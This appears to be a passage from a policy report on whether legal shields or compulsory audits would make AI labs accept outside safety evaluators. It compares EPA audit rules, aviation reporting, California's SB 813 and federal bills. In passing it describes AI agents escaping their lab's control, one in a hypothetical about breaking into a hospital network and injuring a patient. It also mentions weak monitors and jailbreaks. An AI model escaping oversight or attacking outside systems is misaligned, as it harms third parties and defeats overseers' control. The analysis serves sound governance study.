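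Disclosures of minor violations also took up a lot of EPA staff time. According to Hester, the agency came to doubt that the few important disclosures justified processing so many minor ones, and in 2015 it introduced an online system that clears certain routine violations automatically. A company that discloses anything more serious receives only an acknowledgement and may not learn whether it qualifies for the discount unless EPA later brings a case. The National Law Review reported that EPA's inspector general found the agency lacked adequate controls to screen disclosures for crimes and imminent hazards.

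### Did companies obey the law more often?

A shield can increase auditing or disclosure without improving compliance. In Stafford's model, a discount on fines for self-reported violations leads some facilities to find and repair violations that would otherwise have continued. It also leads some facilities that would have complied to risk a violation, because they can report it later and pay a smaller fine. Unless regulators also inspect more often or raise the full fine, the discount can't increase the number of facilities that comply from the start, though it can still reduce pollution by getting violations repaired sooner.

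*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies improved their compliance and environmental performance after they disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. A 2008 version of the study reported that such facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Toffel and Short found the improvement at facilities with clean records, but found no evidence of it at those with a history of problems.

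That difference matters because regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that policed themselves, which was easier to justify at plants with clean records than at plants with bad ones. Disclosure was also voluntary, so managers who were already improving their plants may have been more willing to disclose.

The evidence on privilege laws is less favourable. Khanna and Diah found that facilities in states with these laws were significantly less likely to comply with the Clean Air Act, while immunity laws had no significant effect. States with worse compliance might have been more likely to pass privilege laws, so the laws may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a privilege protects a company that finds a violation and does nothing, whereas EPA's discount requires the company to fix it. Guerrero and Innes's results above also suggest that a shield's terms matter.

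Researchers disagree about whether audits themselves improve compliance. Khanna and Diah found that facilities that audited were more likely to comply with air-pollution rules. Evans, Liu and Stafford found no significant long-term effect on compliance with hazardous-waste rules in Michigan. Their later paper, *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (2012), points out that the two studies covered different kinds of pollution and different periods. One also measured auditing by parent company and the other by facility. In the 2012 paper's own analysis of air pollution in Michigan, the estimated effect of auditing depended on whether the analysis accounted for how firms made decisions.

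Evans and colleagues could identify audits in Michigan because a company there must notify the state before an audit to qualify for immunity. Texas also collects such notices, and in 2019 it received 2,421 of them and 839 reports of violations from the facilities themselves. The notices give regulators and researchers a record of audits that produced no disclosure.

### Narrower shields in other fields

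Other industries have shields that protect particular kinds of information and leave the rest open.

| Shield | What it protects | Main conditions and exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-lending self-tests | Results of tests a lender runs on its own compliance with lending-discrimination law | The lender must correct likely violations; existing loan files stay available |
| Patient-safety reporting | Safety reports and analyses that hospitals prepare for approved patient-safety organisations | Medical records and separately kept information stay available; a criminal court can order disclosure in limited cases |
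| Voluntary aviation reporting | Reporters' identities; some pilots and airlines also avoid penalties | Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Companies that share signs of a cyber threat or defences against it | Protects the sharing, not the weak security that let an attacker in |
| Bank supervision | Existing privileges over documents that a bank gives its supervisors | Creates no new privilege and does not restrict the supervisor that receives the document |

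Congress created the fair-lending privilege in 1996 for tests that banks run on themselves. For example, a bank might send white and black testers with similar finances to ask about a mortgage and compare how its staff treat them. If the results suggest that discrimination probably occurred, the bank keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action. The privilege doesn't cover a statistical study of loans the bank has already made, because the bank did not create that information through a test. The bank also loses the privilege if it publishes the results or uses them to defend itself.

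The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals share accounts of mistakes with outside organisations that look for patterns across many hospitals. A hospital can't hide a patient's medical record by sending one of these organisations a copy. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that the federal law did not protect reports that state law required hospitals to keep about harmful incidents. If legislators protected AI evaluations on the same terms, the incident reports that SB 53 requires would probably not be protected.

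In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines. The crash led to a reporting scheme run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also punish them. So in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports and removing names. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if no accident or crime was involved and the FAA has found no violation by that pilot in the past five years.

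Airlines have a separate programme that works more like EPA's policy, and Southwest Airlines misused it in 2007. Southwest disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on dozens of aircraft, but it kept flying them, and an FAA supervisor let it. This broke the programme's most important condition for safety, that the airline stop the violation it has disclosed. Other FAA inspectors complained, Congress held hearings, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

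The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a threat with the government or each other. The shared information is also exempt from public-records requests, and sharing it does not waive legal privilege (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). The law first expired in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Industry groups want it extended to 2035, but the current renewal ends on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

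The repeated deadlines give some idea of how companies respond when legal protection is uncertain. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, said he had not seen much change in sharing but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). This is one person's impression, but it is plausible that companies with established arrangements would continue while newcomers waited. Daniel also wants the law to cover AI threats more clearly, including distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

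The bank rule is the narrowest of these shields. In many industries, a company that gives its regulator a privileged legal memo risks having to give it to private plaintiffs too. Since 2006, federal law has let banks show such documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. The rule doesn't protect ordinary business records, because they were never privileged.

### Which conditions would suit AI labs?

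EPA's conditions for prompt disclosure, correction and prevention would suit some AI findings well. In the earlier example, a lab's published framework promises that a monitor reviews every agent. If an evaluator finds that a tenth of the agents aren't connected to the monitor, the lab can report the violation within 21 days and probably fix it within 60. It could then receive a lower penalty without hiding anything from the state.

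The monitor's low detection rate, by contrast, may not violate any rule. Pollution permits often set numerical limits, but labs write their own safety frameworks. A penalty discount doesn't help a lab with a finding that carries no penalty, even though a plaintiff could use that finding after an accident. The discount might also encourage labs to report clear but trivial violations, such as a late summary, and say nothing about serious weaknesses that no rule covers.

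A fixed deadline for repairs would work poorly for flaws in the model itself, which a lab may not know how to remove. The exclusion for repeat violations would also be hard to adapt to jailbreaks. A lab would soon lose the discount if regulators treated every new jailbreak as a repeat of the last one, but the exclusion would rarely apply if they treated each as new.

Other conditions would need changes to fit outside evaluators. EPA gives no discount for violations found through a legally required audit, so under the same rule nothing that Illinois's compulsory auditors find from 2028 would qualify. The 21-day period starts when an employee or agent has good reason to suspect a violation, and EPA may treat on-site contractors as agents. An embedded evaluator's suspicion could therefore start the period before she has told the lab anything. A regulator could avoid this by starting the period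 when the lab receives her written report. A lab might also lose the discount if the evaluator published before the lab had reported the violation, which would give it a legitimate reason to ask for an advance copy.

EPA's exclusion for serious harm would be easier to apply to AI labs. It would limit leniency to dangers that a lab catches before they cause serious harm, and a patient could still sue if an escaped AI agent delayed their treatment. The Southwest case suggests also requiring the lab to stop using an unsafe system, or at least restrict it, while working on a repair.

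The small number of labs would make anonymity much harder to preserve. Thousands of pilots can report similar mistakes, but few companies run AI agents at the scale of the largest labs. Even without a name, a description of an unusual incident could identify the lab to its competitors, its staff and anyone suing it. But a regulator could read every disclosure from a few labs closely and check the repairs, which EPA could not do for thousands of companies.

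It would also be hard to measure whether a shield worked. Even a survey of 988 plants could not rule out a small effect on auditing, and five labs are too few for a reliable statistical conclusion. Researchers would have to compare individual evaluations from before and after the shield took effect. Notices like those in Michigan and Texas would help them find evaluations that ended without a report.

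AI also lacks much of the enforcement that gave factories a reason to audit. SB 53 does not set up routine inspections, and the state is unlikely to discover a faulty internal monitor by itself. A lab that expects nobody to find a violation gains little from a discount on the fine. It may still want an evaluator's help to prevent accidents, but not because of the discount.

Privileges that depend on secrecy are the least suited to outside evaluation, because independent evaluators want to publish. A lab with a privilege like the one for fair-lending tests would lose it by allowing publication, so it would have a new reason to insist on confidentiality. A penalty discount and the bank rule don't create this conflict, and the bank rule also doesn't require anyone to define a violation. A similar rule for AI would let a lab show its regulator a privileged investigation of an incident without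 having to give it to plaintiffs. It would not cover METR or any other private evaluator unless legislators extended it to them.

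## Which legal protections for labs have been proposed, and what would they cost?

EPA's policy and the fair-lending privilege reward companies for finding and correcting their own violations. Several of the protections proposed for AI labs would instead reward them for having a certificate or a published safety plan. The broadest is immunity, which would stop injured people from recovering any damages from a lab. Legislators have so far preferred weaker protections, and California's new law only lets a court consider an audit as evidence. Labs have publicly asked for relief from state laws, government orders and lawsuits over catastrophes, but seldom for protection from what an outside evaluator might find.

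| Proposal | What a lab gets | Condition | Who bears the loss if the evaluator is wrong | Known but uncorrected flaws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Immunity from injury and property claims | A valid certificate for the model | The victim | Protected, unless the misconduct is intentional | Replaced |
| California SB 813, amended in 2025 | Presumption of due care | A valid certificate for the model | The victim, unless she can rebut the presumption | Punishable if the victim can prove them | Replaced |
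| California SB 813, as enacted | An audit counts as evidence | An audit that follows a recognised standard | Whoever would bear it under ordinary law | Punishable | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Immunity for catastrophes | A published safety protocol and transparency report | No evaluator takes part | Punishable if the lab was reckless | Not enacted |
| EU Code of Practice | An easier way to show compliance, and possibly lower fines | Signing and following the Code | Whoever would bear it under ordinary law | Punishable | In use |
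| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Court review before the government blocks a model, and relief from some state laws | None beyond obeying the bill | Whoever would bear it under ordinary law | Victims can still sue | Anthropic plans to revise it |

### How SB 813 lost its shield

Under the March 2025 version of the bill, California's Attorney General would approve private certifiers, and a lab would have to tell its certifier about incidents and the risks it had detected. If a model had a valid certificate when it injured someone, the lab could defeat any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

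In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), staff gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems with a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on public streets anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family would have borne the loss, since neither the company nor the developer intended the death and so neither could have been made to pay damages. The certifier might have lost its state approval.

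The committee also warned that the shield would discourage companies from examining certified models for dangers, because a company can hardly intend a harm it doesn't know about. The committee was describing companies that deploy models, but the same reasoning applies to labs. The bill would have encouraged labs to have a model evaluated for certification but discouraged them from evaluating it again afterward.

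In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had been careful until the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. The version an Assembly committee considered in July 2026 contained neither the immunity nor the presumption.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a voluntary scheme into law in September 2026, effective 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors can accept market-rate fees from the labs they assess, but the fees can't depend on the result.

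The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes a company's audit to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A lab could show a jury the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person could reply that the audit was shallow. The law does not stop them from using the auditor's findings.

Other legislators have taken up the idea of verification organisations without the original legal shield. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2026 orders a study of these organisations, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would license them and require large labs to use them.

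### Immunity without an evaluation

Illinois's SB 3444 required less of labs than SB 813 did. It covered "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, a lab would have been immune if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A lab that met these conditions could still have been liable for an accident that seriously injured 99 people, but immune for one that injured 100.

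A lab that ignored an evaluator's serious warning might have been reckless, so labs could still have been punished for some known flaws. In terms of the earlier rule, the shield would have lowered V, the value of finding and fixing a flaw, because the lab would have had fewer lawsuits to prevent. The exception for recklessness would also have raised L, the legal cost of the finding, because the lab could have lost its immunity after a warning. Both changes make a lab less willing to admit an evaluator.

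Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the bill set "the bar very low" because a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when the activity is highly dangerous (Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would have given labs near-total protection in return for a weak requirement. OpenAI backed the bill, while Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Illinois later enacted SB 315, which both companies supported.

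Two federal proposals would also protect labs without requiring an evaluation. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors, use their products. Developers would first have to publish a model card and key design specifications, according to PYMNTS. In March 2026 the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). This would reduce a lab's legal exposure from many jailbreak findings, since jailbreaks matter mostly because criminals could use them, but it would do little for a lab whose own AI agent escapes.

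### What labs have asked for

OpenAI has made the most direct requests. It backed SB 3444, and in its March 2025 reply to a White House consultation, it proposed that companies that voluntarily share their models with the federal government get relief from state AI laws. This is close to asking for protection in exchange for testing, although the government would do the testing. Google argued in the same consultation that developers often can't see or control how others use their models, and shouldn't be responsible for misuse.

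In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic proposed that evaluators keep details such as a model's architecture and cost confidential, but otherwise be generally free to publish, even about the lab's conduct during the review. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes these terms. These confidentiality terms seem narrower than those in Anthropic's own agreement with METR, which lets the company redact any non-public information. Anthropic could adopt the narrower terms by contract without waiting for a law.

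The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups want auditors to have a duty to protect trade secrets, "shareholder interests" and other business information unless the law compels disclosure. Almost any damaging finding could affect shareholders, so this duty might prevent auditors from publishing much.

The Chamber and TechNet opposed SB 813 even when it still offered a complete liability shield, partly because it excluded industry from the certifying organisations. The Chamber also objected to vague terms such as "heightened care". In August 2026 the software trade group BSA argued that legislators should establish where independent verification is necessary before regulating the organisations that might perform it. The groups' opposition suggests that they did not think the shield was worth the rules attached to it, though they represent many companies besides labs.

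Advocates and researchers have mostly sought protection for evaluators rather than labs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbors for outside evaluators. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* reported similar support among respondents to the federal agency's consultation, some of whom doubted that AI companies should have a safe harbor for harm their systems cause.

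Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that nobody knows who is liable when a system passes an independent evaluation and later causes harm. Evaluators therefore face open-ended liability, which discourages new ones from entering the field. Protecting evaluators from liability could increase their number, but an injured person might have one fewer party to sue.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

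On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would require labs to undergo independent evaluations. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

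The draft would mainly protect labs against the government. Commerce could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the lab, its users and the public.

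The order behind the Fable 5 shutdown gives Anthropic a reason to want a judge involved, but the draft bill might not have prevented it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the bill would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place.

The draft would also override frontier AI laws such as SB 53 and the New York and Illinois statutes, but it would not give labs immunity from lawsuits. Cimino, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said that the risk threshold "does not absolve companies of liability" and that the draft preserves state common law on liability. A patient injured by an escaped agent could therefore still sue for negligence. The effect on a case like California's against OpenAI is less clear, because the state relies on its unfair competition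 statute as well as public nuisance law. The draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which might limit the orders a state could obtain.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, criticised the draft for letting evaluators certify their own qualifications. He expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model. He also noted that it does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that the draft would override many state laws without creating federal rules that could change over time.

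After the criticism, Cimino promised to revise the provisions on state law and said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He defended the court's role as a safeguard against abuse of the power to halt a model, but accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody can use that power. Mowshowitz responded that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and defend its decision in court afterwards. An evaluator chosen by the lab might be the government's only source of information from inside the company, so requiring Commerce to build a separate case could cause a dangerous delay.

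The draft would give a lab less reason to fear that a minor jailbreak would lead Commerce to block its model under the new law. But if an evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, the government would hear about it within days, and the lab could not prevent this by negotiating a redaction.

### Does following the EU Code prove compliance?

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, labs can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes harmonised standards, which are technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Unlike the Code, those standards create a formal presumption of conformity, which means that regulators must treat a lab that follows them as compliant with the duties they cover unless regulators can show otherwise.

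Signing the Code still has legal benefits. The Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, while a lab that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission must also take a lab's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. This is the closest measure in the table to a penalty discount, but it has no fixed size and, unlike EPA's discount, does not specifically reward reporting a violation.

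Despite this benefit, Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainties for developers and went beyond the Act.

A signatory that leaves a known flaw uncorrected can still be fined, and an injured person can still sue. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, and they let courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that labs submit, but an injured person could still ask a court for the lab's own copy of an evaluator's report.

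### Keeping findings out of evidence

None of the proposals in the table would bar a plaintiff from using an evaluator's findings. Aviation law provides a possible model for such a bar. Nobody can use a US National Transportation Safety Board accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident, though lawyers can use the factual records that investigators collect.

A similar rule for AI might exclude METR's conclusions about a faulty monitor but admit the test logs. An injured person would then have to pay her own expert to interpret the logs, and would bear the loss if she couldn't afford one. She would also have more trouble proving that executives knew about the flaw if the rule excluded the report that warned them. Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting a report only if the lab promptly fixes the flaw, as the fair-lending privilege does for lenders. But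 the Safety Board is a government agency, so the case for protecting a report would be weaker if the lab chose the evaluator.

### Would protection bring better testing?

Supporters of legal protection expect it to make labs more open. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls immunity a "carrot" that governments can offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. A lab that no longer fears a finding will be used against it can show an evaluator more and correct problems earlier. A group of academics and civil society experts who supported the original SB 813 argued that independent experts could also update safety standards faster than a government agency.

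The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that a careful lab doesn't need a shield. Courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so a lab could use a rigorous certificate in its defence. A shield would make the most difference when the certificate was weak and the victim would otherwise have won. This is a strong objection, but certainty is worth more to a lab than it implies. A lab that might win at trial could still want to avoid the trial, and might accept more testing in return.

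Immunity can also make safety spending unprofitable. As an invented example, suppose a certified model has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $500 million of harm, for an expected harm of $10 million a year. A better monitor would halve that chance and cost $4 million a year. A lab liable for all the harm would save $5 million a year in expected damages by buying the monitor, but a lab with immunity would save nothing. If the lab instead had a presumption that defeated half of victims' claims, it would save $2.5 million, which is still less than the monitor's cost. Legal protection therefore improves safety only if certification prevents more harm than the lab's reduced caution allows.

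That depends on certifiers being strict. The Senate Judiciary Committee expected competing certifiers to lower their standards to attract clients. The original bill let the Attorney General revoke a certifier's approval if a certified model caused significant harm, but revocation would come after the harm. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on results removes one incentive for leniency, but an auditor may still hope that the lab will hire it again.

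*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It points to a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The group's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend remain very hard to build. This is a good reason not to make a certificate decisive in court. Under the enacted SB 813, a court can disregard a poor audit because it is only evidence, whereas the original bill would have required the court to accept the certificate.

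### A flaw the evaluator missed and one the lab ignored

Suppose the lab in the earlier hospital example had a valid certificate under the 2025 version of SB 813 that offered a presumption of due care. The certifier examined the monitor but missed that a tenth of the lab's agents weren't connected to it, and nobody at the lab knew either. One of those agents broke into the hospital's network, delaying a patient's treatment and injuring her.

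The court would presume that the lab had been careful. To rebut that presumption, the patient might need an expert to testify that a careful company would have compared its list of agents with the monitor's records. If she couldn't find such evidence, she would bear the loss from the certifier's mistake, unless she could bring a product liability claim that doesn't depend on whether the lab was careful.

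Now suppose an embedded evaluator had told the lab's executives about the unconnected agents six months earlier, and they had done nothing. The patient could use that report to rebut the presumption. Her case would then be much the same as under current law, including a possible claim for punitive damages.

Under the immunity in the March 2025 bill, she would probably lose in both cases, because leaving a known flaw unfixed usually isn't the same as intending to hurt someone. Under the enacted law, she would have no presumption to overcome, and the jury would weigh the audit with the other evidence.

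The presumption would therefore keep the penalty for ignoring a known flaw, but it would also give a certified lab a reason to deny the embedded evaluator access. Without her report, the executives might never have learned of the flaw, and the patient would have had much more trouble rebutting the presumption. Legislators could weaken this incentive by ending the presumption when a lab refuses reasonable requests for further evaluation or fails to correct a reported flaw on time.

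## Does compulsory evaluation remove the chilling effect?

Compulsory evaluation can stop labs from turning evaluators away, but a lab that must hire an auditor can still avoid a damaging finding by picking a lenient one or showing the auditor very little. No mandate for AI labs has run long enough to produce results. The closest test so far is New York City's audit law for hiring software, which gave employers so much discretion that researchers couldn't tell who was obeying it.

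### How a mandate changes a lab's choice

In the earlier rule, a mandate raises N, the penalty for refusing. It also removes most of R, the reputational gain, because a lab earns little credit for doing what the law requires.

Under the earlier numbers, with a legal cost of 80 and no reputational gain, full access costs the lab 9 on average and narrow access costs 4.5. A penalty above 4.5 for refusing access makes the lab admit the evaluator, but no penalty for refusal, however large, makes it grant her more than narrow access. To get full access, the law would have to penalise narrow access too, again by more than 4.5. Alternatively, it could halve the legal cost of flaws that the lab corrects. Full access would then cost 1 and narrow access 2.5, so the lab would prefer full access.

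A penalty discount can still be useful under a mandate, as long as labs control how much evaluators see. If the law fixed the depth of access exactly, the discount would not increase access and would weaken labs' incentive to build safely.

A mandate would help labs that already volunteer, because hosting evaluators would no longer single a lab out if every large lab had to accept them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) called for legislation to require independent monitors at all AI companies. The same month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders, arguing that audits must be mandatory because voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow.

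But mandates tend to raise L, the legal exposure from a finding, as well as N. Under the bills now before Congress, a finding that would only embarrass a lab today could stop it from releasing a model, which would give the lab a stronger reason to keep the evaluator from discovering the problem.

Liability for accidents, by contrast, raises V if a lab must pay for the harm its model does whether or not it knew of the flaw, because the lab then gains more from finding the flaw first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, argues that the framework's other obligations would lack force unless labs were liable for severe harms and had no general immunity, but that the framework doesn't yet include a workable liability standard.

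### What the mandates require

The newest US measure is an agreement by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX owns xAI, so the agreement covers a lab that has accepted little outside scrutiny. But the agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A lab that misses the deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure.

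| Rule | Who evaluates | Who sees the findings | What a bad finding can lead to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outsiders chosen by the lab | The lab and the EU's AI Office | More safeguards, a delayed release, or a fine if the lab has broken the AI Act | In use for signatories |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor hired by the lab | The lab, and the state if it investigates | A penalty if the audit reveals a violation | Audits start in 2028 |
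| FRONTIER Act, July version | An auditor and, for the largest labs, a licensed verifier the lab retains | The Commerce Department and attorneys general; the public gets a redacted audit report | Daily penalties or an emergency order | Since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Presumably the Commerce regulator that approves releases | No approval to release the model | Introduced |
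| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the lab | The government | A blocked release or civil penalties | Discussion draft |

Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to running their own tests. A lab can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if the lab searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the lab must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

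The first exception is more troubling because it lets the lab judge whether the new model is as safe as the old one, which is much of what an outside evaluator would check. The lab must still justify that judgment, and its report to the AI Office must include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or explain why it used no outside evaluators.

A lab that hasn't signed the EU's code of practice, such as Meta, must still test its models under Article 55 of the AI Act, but that article doesn't require outside testers. Article 92 is the only rule in force that lets a regulator choose the evaluator and overrule a lab's refusal. Under it, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the source code. It can do this when the lab's own documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk,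 and it can fine a lab that refuses.

In Illinois, large labs will choose and pay their own auditors. The Massachusetts Senate has passed its own provision, but a Senate vote alone does not make it law.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits.

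Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. She and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original version in July, seven weeks after a draft of the much longer Great American AI Act appeared. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act as the core of that longer bill. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, so its details may have changed.

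The July version is the most specific about what evaluators could see. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a lab with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit of its compliance. A lab with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records "at any time". The penalty for a violation could reach $1 million a day, so a lab that stalled its verifier for a month might owe $30 million. California's SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation at $1 million, however long it lasts.

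A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. Anthropic's draft bill, which Hashim judged much weaker, would require the department to persuade a court first.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A lab could lose months of sales because of an evaluator's finding, but refusing access would be pointless, because the lab could not get approval without an evaluation.

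The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the labs to test models before the labs' own staff could use them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three but criticise its timing, since most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It is also the only one with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy. Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

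### What labs would still control

A compliance audit checks whether a lab kept its promises, so the lab influences the audit's scope when it writes them. A vague promise, like the "appropriate monitoring" in the earlier example, is hard to break, so compulsory audits could encourage vaguer frameworks. The July FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and having verifiers assess the broader question of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But there is no agreed way to assess this. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that there is little agreement even about which risks matter most and how they might arise.

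The timing of a compulsory evaluation depends on how the scheme is designed. An annual auditor may examine a model long after its release, and a lab that knows the date can prepare for the audit. Requiring approval before release avoids the delay but adds pressure to finish the evaluation quickly. Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly require a test before internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

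Depth of access is hard to write into law because what evaluators need changes with the technology. The EU Code calls for "adequate" access and gives 20 business days as an example of enough testing time. That is far more than the week that Apollo Research and the UK institute got with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a lab could allow 20 days and still withhold the incident records that would help an evaluator decide where to look. A right to see all records at any time is much harder to evade.

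A mandate also makes the choice of evaluator more important, because labs that would once have refused evaluation now have a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, so an auditor that upset one client could lose a fifth of its potential customers. Licensing sets a minimum level of competence but does little about this dependence. The July FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether verifiers remained independent, which might reveal the problem but would not fix it. Having the regulator assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on all labs would do more to reduce their dependence on individual clients.

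Finally, a right to see every document doesn't give evaluators access to findings that were never written down. After the Capital One ruling, lawyers asked breach investigators for fewer written reports, and labs could also record less if a mandate made findings legally riskier. The law would have to specify what labs must record as well as what they must disclose.

### What happened in New York City

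New York City's Local Law 144 shows why such details matter. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use software that largely decides whom to hire or promote only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Employers must post a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the software.

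The city's law lets an employer keep using software with a poor ratio. But US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so posting one exposes the employer to lawsuits. The city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer with a bad result therefore had a reason to hide it, as does a lab that receives a critical report from an evaluator.

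For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

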